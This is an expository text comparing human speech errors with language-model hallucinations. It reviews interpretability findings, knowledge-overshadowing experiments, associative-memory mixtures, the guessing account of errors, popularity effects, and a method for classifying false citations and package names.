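Because every layer adds to the same vector, many parts of the model contribute to the final scores. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) separated these contributions in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. Some attention heads respond mainly to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, whatever the question. When the question is about Michael Jordan's country, one such head still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads respond mainly to the relation. When the question is about a capital city, they raise the scores of many capitals, mostly regardless of the country.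 Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward networks also raise the scores of answers of the right type. The correct answer tends to get the highest score because all these contributions add to it.

The following example uses invented scores for the capital of Australia and only four possible answers.

| Candidate | From the subject (Australia) | From the relation (capital of) | Total score | Probability |
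|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Sydney | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Paris | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.09 |
| dollar | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.03 |

Neither source would have chosen Canberra alone. The subject favours Sydney, and the relation favours Canberra and Paris equally. The last column comes from the softmax function, which turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

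Only the differences between scores matter, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. If Sydney's link to Australia were 1.5 points stronger, its probability would rise to 0.58, overtaking Canberra even though Canberra's score stayed the same. A wrong answer with a strong link to the subject can therefore win even if the model has learned the right answer.

The competition is graded, as in both Dell's model and WEAVER++. The softmax resembles the selection ratio in WEAVER++, since both divide one item's strength by the total. But a low ratio in WEAVER++ mainly causes delay. A standard transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, so a strong competitor takes probability from the right answer without slowing the model down. In this respect, a language model is closer to Dell's model. A language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers,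 but it produces each of those tokens in the same way.

Dell's model adds noise to every node, whereas a transformer computes essentially the same scores each time it reads the same text. Randomness enters later, when the software draws a token. Information also flows through the layers in only one direction, so the transformer has no equivalent of the feedback from sounds to words that Dell proposed.

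### Candidates that are active together

The logit lens shows that several tokens have high scores at once, but a high score in a middle layer might have no effect on the answer. To test whether a lower-ranked candidate matters, researchers can suppress the top one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept.

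In one test, the model read about a pregnant patient with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and signs of liver trouble, and had to suggest the next symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, were the most active, but features for disorders of the bile system were active too. The model's most likely suggestions, such as problems with vision, fitted preeclampsia. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common sign of bile disorders, which had therefore been competitors in the psycholinguists' sense. The team chose its examples from cases where its method had worked, and the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

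Questions with several right answers provide more systematic evidence. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked two models to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed the lists that were entirely correct. At each step, the feed-forward networks raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already written. Later layers lowered the scores of those already used. So the answers were active together from the start, and the model needed a separate mechanism to avoid repeating itself.

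A model can also take until late in its computation to settle on an answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as a country's capital. The logit lens showed a clear preference for either the learned answer or the one in the prompt mainly in the late layers. Rewording the question could by itself shift the probability of the learned answer by as much as 95 percentage points. It is therefore risky to treat a model's output as a slip from its "real" answer.

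*HalluSAE* (2026) identifies features that accompany false answers and labels some of them "entity confusion". The label is the researchers' interpretation of the examples that activate a feature. It suggests that the model substituted one entity for another, but doesn't establish that the two competed.

### A signal that a name is familiar

Models also carry information about whether they have anything to recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one internal signal in Google's Gemma 2 models that is active on familiar names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another that is active on unfamiliar ones, such as "Michael Joordan". Both signals work for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

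When the team strengthened the signal for unfamiliar subjects in the smaller chat model, the model refused almost every question about unfamiliar people and works, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the signal for familiar subjects led it to invent facts about a made-up player. The signal for unfamiliar subjects seems to work by weakening the attention heads that extract attributes, so it interrupts the last step of recall.

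Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a "can't answer" reply are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, but it named a seemingly random sport when the team switched on the "known answer" features. The team needed strong interventions to get such effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

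A familiar name can keep the model from refusing to answer even when the model lacks the particular fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some features for known names and answers were weakly active. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused instead.

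WEAVER++ checks the chosen word against the intended concept. The signals in Gemma and Claude instead affect whether the model answers at all. Once a familiar name has led the model to answer, these signals don't verify that the title belongs to the author.

### How two people could become one

So far, the examples concern one answer taking the place of another. A blend needs two choices that draw on different sources. Suppose that Marta Lindberg is a cellist and Marta Lindgren is a botanist, and that both come from Uppsala. (Both are invented.) A user who has forgotten the surname asks who Marta from Uppsala is and what she does. Lindberg is active at 0.6 and Lindgren at 0.4. If the model drew the surname and the profession independently in these proportions, it would produce the following answers:

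| Surname | Cellist | Botanist |
|---|---|---|
| Lindberg | 36% | 24% |
| Lindgren | 24% | 16% |

The blends, "Lindberg the botanist" and "Lindgren the cellist", would each make up 24% of the answers, or 48% together. Both are false whichever Marta the user meant. The blends' combined share grows as the two women's activations get closer. It would be 50% if the activations were equal, and 18% if they were 0.9 and 0.1.

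A real model doesn't make the two choices independently, because the surname it writes becomes part of its input. After "Lindberg", the early layers can build a representation of the cellist, and attention can extract her profession from it. If the profession then matches the surname 80% of the time, only 20% of the answers are blends. Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If three details each matched the surname 80% of the time, independently, all three would match in only 51% of answers.

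Greedy decoding would remove the blends from this example, since Lindberg is the most likely answer at both choices. It would produce a blend only if the most likely answer changed between the surname and the profession. This could happen if the question mentioned a botanical garden, which might affect the choice of profession much more than the choice of surname.

Producing text one token at a time is not enough to cause blends, because a model with perfect probabilities would never write "cellist" after "Lindgren". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the general point that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and attributes errors to how models fit their training data. Blends happen when the text written so far constrains the next choice too weakly.

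This can happen in several ways. The names may begin with the same tokens. If the software splits the surnames into "Lind" and "berg" or "gren", then "Marta Lind" fits both women, and the name so far would not help the model choose between their professions. A complete name may also be ambiguous. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, found that the models of the time chose the right reading of ambiguous names 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% with underspecified prompts. The link between a name and a detail may be weak because the training text rarely mentioned them together. Once a wrong detail appears, it becomes part of the model's input and makes the problem worse, because later tokens have to fit "Lindberg the botanist".

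Yan and Jia found that when a model writes a list, the text so far also pushes it away from answers it has already given. This helps it move on to the next city, but it means that feedback doesn't always hold the model to one item.

Speakers and models also differ in where they can join items. Someone who says "herrible" breaks the words inside a syllable, because speech production has a stage that assembles individual sounds. A text model has no such stage and can join two items only where one token ends and the next begins. Common words are often single tokens, so they usually can't be split, but names, titles and whole statements have many places where a join could occur. Any blends that models produce should therefore look more like "Lindgren the cellist" than like "Pad".

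### Words chosen in advance

Blends would be even rarer if a model settled on several parts of an answer before writing the first. Evidence that models plan this way would also weaken the objection that they have no speech plan to depart from.

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. Before the model wrote the first word of that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. It ended the line with "rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". For 25 other poems, they inserted a word of their own into the model's plan, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. If a model had settled on "rabbit" and then wrote "habit" without any interference, the error would be very close to a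 human slip. The experiments show that such a plan can exist, but not that models ever depart from one by mistake.

Models don't always plan this way. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that even large Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested three families of open models and found that whether a plan affects the output depends on the model's size and design. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial grammars and found plans that mainly covered the next few tokens. Planning could therefore protect a name and the profession right after it, but probably not a detail two sentences later.

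Hanna and Ameisen also had models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". The article comes first but depends on the noun. In the version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), features for "accountant" were active before the article and led the model to write "an". The smallest versions always wrote "a". In Fromkin's speech error "an arrent curgument", the article adapted to sounds that had moved. But a language model can't revise an article it has already written, so a wrong article should change the noun instead. After a mistaken "a", for example, the model might write "bookkeeper".

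### Interference between stored patterns

There is also a mathematical theory in which two memories merge into a false one. An associative memory stores patterns in such a way that an incomplete or noisy version leads back to the original. One widely studied version repeatedly replaces its current state $x$ with a weighted average of the stored patterns $\xi_1, \xi_2, \dots$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \sum_{\mu} \frac{e^{\beta\, x \cdot \xi_\mu}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\, x \cdot \xi_\nu}}\; \xi_\mu$$

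The product $x \cdot \xi_\mu$ measures how similar the state is to a stored pattern, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weight is concentrated on the most similar one. The weights come from a softmax, as in transformer attention. Retrieval ends when the state stops changing.

In the simplest case, two patterns are stored at +1 and −1 on a line, with $\beta = 1.5$. A state that starts on the positive side settles at about +0.86, and one that starts on the negative side settles at about −0.86, so the memory keeps the two patterns separate. If the patterns are moved closer together, to +0.5 and −0.5, every starting point leads to 0, halfway between them. This single stable state, which matches neither pattern, is a mixture state. The result fits the prediction that blends come from the closest competitors, since the patterns merged only because they were close.

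*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different rule that can create mixtures without destroying the originals. Applied to the patterns at +1 and −1, again with $\beta = 1.5$, it gives three stable states: +1, −1 and a new one at 0. People who know both "horrible" and "terrible" still occasionally say "herrible", so this rule is the better analogy for speech errors. In tests on image collections, the new states included plausible pictures that had not been stored.

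The theory only partly applies to language models. A transformer's attention resembles the older rule, under which the originals are lost when a mixture forms, rather than the rule Hoover and colleagues proposed. Each layer also makes a single update with its own weights, while an associative memory repeats the same update until it settles. Most importantly, a language model must output a token. A vector halfway between "berg" and "gren" would give both tokens similar probabilities, and the software would pick one. A mixture inside the model would therefore show up as a near tie between two tokens, or as details of two people attached to one name, but not as a new syllable.

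### Guessing without a right answer to find

All these mechanisms require the model to have learned something relevant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a rival explanation that doesn't require competition between related memories. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If the training text mentions many of them only once, there are probably many more that it doesn't mention. A model trained to match the distribution of its training text will still assign probability to statements about these missing facts, and most of those statements will be false.

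The paper turns this reasoning into a lower bound on the error rate after pretraining. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching real frequencies. For birthdays, $E$ is 364. If 20% of a billion examples contained facts that appeared only once, the error rate would be at least 19% minus $\delta$. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small.

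Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for such an answer and the tenth gave at most partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right improves the expected score. The paper proposes penalizing wrong answers. With a nine-point penalty, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

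This account explains several kinds of error without any appeal to competition:

- Arbitrary facts. Three chatbots gave three different titles for the dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and all were wrong. One was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", which looks like an invention.
- Limits of the model. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". Models may read such a word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hide most of the individual letters.
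- Errors in the training text. A model might answer "Sydney" because people who were mistaken about Australia's capital wrote it.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give some idea of how common guesses are. They asked LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual questions and blocked attention from the subject's name to see how much each answer depended on it. Of the 8,787 wrong answers, 7,381 (84%) did not depend strongly on the subject. The other 1,406 did, and the team calls them associated hallucinations. The test was strict, because a wrong answer counted as dependent only if blocking the name changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, a threshold that some correct answers must also have missed. The share also depends on the questions asked. Wrong answers without a strong dependence on the subject made up 94% of all answers about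 the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, but 34% of those about the most-viewed.

Even a guess involves a kind of competition, since the model has to choose one city from many. But the right city has no particular advantage, and theories of speech errors explain little about such cases because they assume that the speaker knows the word.

The guessing account is also incomplete. It predicts how many errors to expect on rare facts but not which ones, because its proof treats all the wrong answers to a question as interchangeable. If models only guessed, knowing the right answer would not help us predict the wrong one any better than knowing the question alone. Errors about birthdays may well fit this pattern. The paper wrongly credited to Karpathy is harder to classify, because it was a plausible guess for anyone who knew his field and also a real paper with strong links to the subject of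 the question.

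## When a related fact or name takes the place of the right one

Outsiders can't see what Claude had learned about Karpathy, so they can't tell whether the wrong title was a guess. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the training text themselves, because they then know which facts the model could mix up and how often each one appears in the text.

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied errors in which a common fact displaces a rarer one with similar wording. They call this knowledge overshadowing. An earlier paper from the group, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), reported that models combine facts into false statements even when everything in their training text is true.

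### How a common fact displaces a rare one

Suppose a training text contains "Happy New Year" many times and "Happy Groundhog Day" once. After "Happy Groundhog", only the word "Groundhog" indicates that "Day" should come next. If the model writes "Year" instead, the common phrase has overshadowed the rare one, and the error is a substitution.

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues built phrases of this kind from randomly chosen tokens and trained models on them from scratch. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it gave that answer where it was correct:

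$$R = \frac{P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare question})}{P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common question})}$$

If the model ignores the word that distinguishes the two questions, $R$ is 1. If it never gives the common answer to the rare question, $R$ is 0. The team varied three quantities:

- Relative popularity ($P$) is the number of common statements for each rare one. It ranged from 2 to 100.
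- Relative length ($L$) is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that points to the rare answer. By the team's count, "A famous singer in North Korea is" has a relative length of 7, because only "singer" counts against the answer that a model gave, "Kim Jong Un".
- Model size ($S$) is the number of parameters.

The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

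$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The Greek letters and the values with a subscript $c$ are constants fitted to the data. Under such a law, every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to $R$. If $R$ were 0.2 at a ratio of 2 to 1 and 0.3 at 4 to 1 (invented numbers), it would be 0.4 at 8 to 1. The line has to flatten eventually, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time.

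Surprisingly, larger models made more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so lose rare distinctions. They also derive a bound showing that a model generalizes better from the common statements when there are more of them and when their shared wording is longer. The bound covers only the common statements, so it explains errors on the rare ones only if we assume that the model applies the common pattern to them too.

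To test whether the law could predict errors in advance, the team took the lines fitted to random tokens and applied them to models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences that stated artificial facts about times, places and other topics. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, so if the true error rate were 50%, a typical prediction would miss by four percentage points. The predictions were accurate, but the team had set the popularity ratios itself. In real training text, the same fact is worded in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues say that measuring its popularity precisely is still an open problem.

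In one set of training statements, five events, such as "Sylvano Bussotti discovered a passion for jazz music", each came with the question of where it took place and the answer "Dubai". A sixth event, in which the toy maker Majorette decided to move its headquarters, had the answer "Istanbul". After training on such sets, models tended to answer "Dubai" for every event, including the sixth.

### A guess or a lost competition?

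The Dubai example also shows the main weakness of this evidence. A model that had learned nothing about Majorette could still have learned that questions of this form usually have the answer "Dubai". It would then be guessing from the category, and the Istanbul fact would have played no part in its answer. Every study of model substitutions has this problem. A wrong answer of the right type may come from competition with a particular related fact or name, or it may be a popular member of the category that the model gives when it has no better candidate.

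One good reason to expect guesses, described in the previous section, is that training text mentions many facts once or never. Another, from *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), is that a model with too little memory to store every arbitrary fact will tend to accept many false statements as true.

The overshadowing study provides evidence against pure guessing. Each training set contained the rare statement once, whatever the ratio of common to rare statements. The model therefore had the same chance to learn it at 100 to 1 as at 2 to 1, and the extra errors at higher ratios came from adding common statements. So the common fact interferes with the rare one, but the study doesn't show when. The common fact may stop the model from learning the rare one, or may replace it when the model answers. Only the second case resembles a slip of the tongue, because a speaker who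 says "dinner" for "lunch" knows both words.

The second feature is that a change in decoding can recover many right answers without further training. The method, called CoDA, hides one token of the prompt at a time to find the part that the model is neglecting. It then lowers the score of any answer that the model would give without that part:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt with the part hidden})$$

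For example, DeepSeek-V3 was wrong about who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". It answered "Kaplan", the first author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. With invented probabilities, the correction would work as follows:

| Answer | Full title | With "vs Model Architectures" hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 |
| Tay | 0.30 | 0.05 | +1.79 |

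Kaplan is the more likely answer to the full question, but the rest of the title makes Kaplan less likely and Tay six times as likely, so the method picks Tay. To avoid promoting absurd answers, it considers only tokens at least 1% as likely as the top one.

With this method, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the team's questions about the times of events rose from 41.4% to 65.0%, while its scores on general knowledge tests changed little. The times were arbitrary future dates, so a model that had not stored the right one would rarely give it after rejecting the popular one. In many of these cases, the model probably had the rare answer available but gave a stronger one instead, as prediction 3 requires.

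### What models answer when they are wrong

A direct test of prediction 1 would sort wrong answers by their relation to the right ones, as Alderete and colleagues did for speech. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) instead used Wikipedia to compare wrong answers with right ones. They asked six older models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. For each answer, they counted how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it and how many Wikipedia articles mention it together with the subject of the question.

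The second measure tests for co-occurrence bias, the tendency to give an answer because it often appears near the subject, even if the relation is wrong. A model with this bias might name a film's producer as its director. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models learning new facts from ordinary text tend to learn which words occur together instead of how they are related.

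The results for films and songs only weakly support Ni and colleagues' conclusion that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones or more closely associated with the subject. In the five models other than ChatGPT, 44–64% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, and we would expect about 50% if popularity made no difference. Only 5–16% appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The wrong directors ChatGPT named were less popular than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21, although the researchers counted names they couldn't match as zero.

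For birthplaces, by contrast, between 69% and 79% of those five models' wrong cities were more popular than the right ones. ChatGPT made 8,667 errors but gave only about 1,150 different answers, and its median wrong city had 186 language editions, against 75 for the right one. This looks like guessing from the category, since a big city is a reasonable choice when a model has no information about where a player comes from.

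None of this rules out prediction 1, because appearing with the subject and being close to the right answer are different properties. A director of similar films from the same decade would be close to the right answer but might never appear in an article about the film.

Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on the subject, made up 1% of all answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 14% of those about the most-viewed. Their share of wrong answers rose from about 1% to 29%. These results suggest that errors that look like substitutions are mostly about subjects the model knows well, which fits the comparison with slips.

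Prediction 2, that the wrong item keeps the category of the right one, seems to hold for broad categories but not always for narrow ones. "Kim Jong Un" is a person, as the question required, but not a singer. Zhang and colleagues found similar errors in OLMo, a model with public training text. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Both fit "outstanding AI scientists", the part of the description with the most common examples, but not "female".

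### People who share a name

People with the same name offer a natural test, because one question activates information about several of them. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) took 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and had five models write biographies from retrieved passages. Llama-2-13B gave Dick Hanley's dates as 1936 to 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football figure's year of death. Another biography combined details about three men called John Hemming.

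These biographies are blends, and they fit the broad notion of closeness needed to explain the Swedish speech errors. The people in a merged biography can share little beyond a name, but either person's biography would have been an acceptable answer to a request for a biography of Dick Hanley.

FActScore, the standard measure of accuracy at the time, did not detect the problem because it checked each fact separately. If seven facts in a biography are true of the swimmer and three are true of the football figure, the biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's revised measure, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checks them all against the one person who fits best, so the same biography scores 70%. When human annotators assessed two open models, their D-FActScores were 8–16% lower than their FActScores. ChatGPT was much better at keeping facts about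 different people separate.

However, the models were given passages about several people and told to write about one, so they may have misread the passages rather than recalled something wrongly. Sedova and colleagues tested recall more directly. They found that models often had information about several meanings of an ambiguous name but gave better information about the one they tended to choose, which is closer to overshadowing than to blending.

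Newer models rarely confuse people when the prompt includes their profiles. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from four companies could tell which of two similar scientists matched a description. With both profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors on 2,925 questions, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The task was easier than Chiang and Lee's because the scientists had different names.

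### Errors about facts the model knows

The main version of Hu and colleagues' test gave only the scientists' names, so the models had to recall the facts. The team had paired scientists with very similar biographies, and each description fitted both except for one decisive detail. Error rates in this version ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

To find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the team also asked about the decisive detail separately for each scientist. Depending on the model, 36–80% of the errors came on questions where the model had passed both checks, and at most 5.5% came where it had failed both. When DeepSeek without reasoning passed both checks, it still chose the wrong scientist 34% of the time. Some correct answers to the checks may have been lucky guesses, but luck is unlikely to explain so many errors.

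More reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, though it barely helped GPT-5.2 and didn't help Gemini. So the models often had the information to answer correctly even when their quick answer was wrong. This is the closest match to a human substitution so far, since the model has information about both items and picks the wrong one. But the result doesn't establish that similarity caused the errors, because the test didn't include pairs of dissimilar scientists for comparison.

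A second test required no recall. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to get there too. On 500 questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The questions contained all the necessary information, so a strong association must have displaced the right answer, or at least kept the model from working it out.

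### Does popularity work like word frequency?

Researchers use popularity as a stand-in for how often something appears in a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this by showing that how often a name appears in OLMo's training text correlates strongly with its popularity on Wikipedia. If popularity worked like word frequency in the simplest theories of speech, models should give popular wrong answers instead of obscure right ones.

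Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with models making fewer errors in all eight settings when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. With little reasoning, Claude's error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. Models likely do better in these cases because ruling out a scientist requires some information about them, and models have more information about famous ones. Miozzo and Caramazza gave a similar explanation for why common distractor words affect picture naming less than rare ones do.

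Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, reach a different conclusion from multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its right answer fixed and varied the popularity of the three wrong options. When all three were more popular than the right answer, nearly every error was a choice of a more popular option. But that was true by construction, since there were no less popular options to choose. Accuracy is the better test:

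| Model | Wrong options chosen at random | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popularity made almost no difference to the first three models, and Gemma did slightly better against popular wrong options. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous names with little connection to the question are easy to eliminate. But the two larger models did about nine points worse against popular options than against obscure ones. So a popular wrong option can make a model more likely to miss the right answer, but not reliably.

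When models answer freely, the popularity of the right answer matters less than its link to the subject. Ni and colleagues found that models were more often right about films and songs when the subject and the right answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles. For films, the director's popularity had almost no effect after controlling for how often the film and director appeared together. For birthplaces, models did better when the right answer was a popular city, but a model that always guessed popular cities would show the same pattern.

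The main similarity between popularity and word frequency is thus that neither reliably predicts which competitor wins. Popularity most clearly affects guesses, which have no parallel among human slips. The evidence for prediction 3 is stronger if "activation" means how strongly a question is linked to an answer, as in the overshadowing experiments, rather than how well known the answer is.

### Controls that would separate the two

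Models do sometimes guess from the category of the answer. *CLADE* (2026) gave models medical questions and a page that either pointed only to the answer's category or didn't help. On questions about what a drug treats, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 26.0% of the time with a category page. With an unhelpful page, it mostly declined to answer and was wrong 2.2% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the questions themselves, because models also made more errors on the questions paired with category pages when they were given no page.

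To show competition, an experiment has to change the neighbours and leave the category alone. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, did this by teaching a model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from "Bergamo" and "Pasadena". Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The team then measured how much the model's accuracy fell on facts it had known before. After 10,000 new facts, the damage depended on how similar the model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities:

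| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, recombined names cost the model 39 points and random identifiers at most 4. All the groups practised giving countries as answers, so a greater readiness to guess can't explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues explain it with an associative memory like the one in the previous section. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan changes by

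$$\Delta s = \eta \, c \, \rho$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $c$ depends only on the answers, and $\rho$ is the overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan. With enough overlap, "Greece" can overtake "Italy".

This is good evidence that similar items interfere with each other in a model's memory. But the interference happened during training, and the accuracy figures show only that the model lost correct answers. They don't show whether it gave a similar item's answer instead.

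A fuller test would begin with facts the model can state when the question is worded differently. It would use relations with many possible answers, so that a guess would rarely match a particular related answer by chance. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses four such relations, including a person's spouse and a book's author, and avoids ones that are easier to guess, such as a person's profession.

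The test would also need to measure how the model answers when it is only guessing, and questions about invented people could provide that measure. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) found that the internal states of Phi-2, a small model, contain related facts for real people, such as "alternating current" for Tesla, but only fragments of the name for invented ones. An answer about an invented person must therefore come from the category or from the name itself.

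Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a model says 1% of made-up basketball players were born in Denver, but says the same of 15% of real players who spent their careers in Denver and were born elsewhere. Guessing would account for the 1%, and the link between the player and Denver would account for most of the rest. Researchers could then weaken that link inside the model. If the link had been competing with the right birthplace, the model should now give the right one, whereas a model that had only been guessing would name some other city.

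## Citations and software names assembled from real parts

A wrong answer such as "Dubai" is a single item, so it gives few clues about where it came from. A false reference has several parts, such as a title, authors and a journal, and each may come from a different source. Software package names are often compounds, and public registries list almost all the real ones. References and package names are therefore good places to check whether language models join parts of related items, as speakers do when they say "herrible".

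However, it is easy to mistake a made-up name for a blend of real ones. Unrelated words sometimes intrude in human speech because there are so many of them. Similarly, there are so many real papers and packages that a made-up name will often resemble one by coincidence.

### A rule for coding false names

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, count a reference as false if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year disagrees with the record of the real work. They allow for harmless differences, such as those between a preprint and its published version. This is enough to show that a reference is wrong, but not where its parts came from. A comparison with speech errors needs three further steps:

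1. Split the reference into fields, and find the real work that best matches each one.
2. Ignore any match that could easily be a coincidence. Thousands of papers share a year or a conference, and many share a few common surnames.
3. Count the real works that are left. If there are none, the reference is an invention. If there are two or more, it is a blend. If there is one, it is a near miss, unless every field is correct. A complete and correct reference to the wrong work is a substitution.

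The same steps work for package names, with parts of the name in place of fields.

The second step needs a measure of coincidence. Suppose the authors in a false reference resemble those of a real paper. A coder could shuffle the surnames among many false references from the same field, which keeps common names common, and search for each shuffled list in the same database. If $k$ of the $n$ shuffled lists find a match at least as good, the probability of such a match by chance is roughly

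$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

If none of the 99 shuffled lists contains an equally good match, $p$ is 0.01. If 40 of them do, $p$ is 0.41, and the real paper shouldn't count as a parent.

A blend has to pass this test for both of its sources. DeepSeek-V3's error about "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" suggests what a clear case would look like. If the model had written a full reference, the title would have matched Yi Tay's paper, and the listed author, Kaplan, would have matched a better-known paper on the same subject.

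Actual false references are rarely so neat. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* traced this one, from a survey of AI research, to a real paper:

| Field | False reference | Closest real work |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" | "Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases …" |
| Authors | Schramowski, Ceyda Turan, Nora Andersen | Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others |
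| Journal | *Patterns* | *Nature Machine Intelligence* |
| Year | 2022 | 2022 |
| Identifier | A DOI in the form that *Patterns* uses | A different DOI |

The authors' names are the strongest evidence, because three surnames are unlikely to match by chance in the same order and on the same subject. Nothing identifies a second paper, because *Patterns* has published too many to single one out, and the form of the DOI follows from the journal. The reference is therefore a near miss, though a distant one, since only the year is entirely right. The two wrong first names have the right initials. A writer who had seen only "C. Turan" and "N. Andersen" would have had to guess the rest, so the wrong names don't require a second source either.

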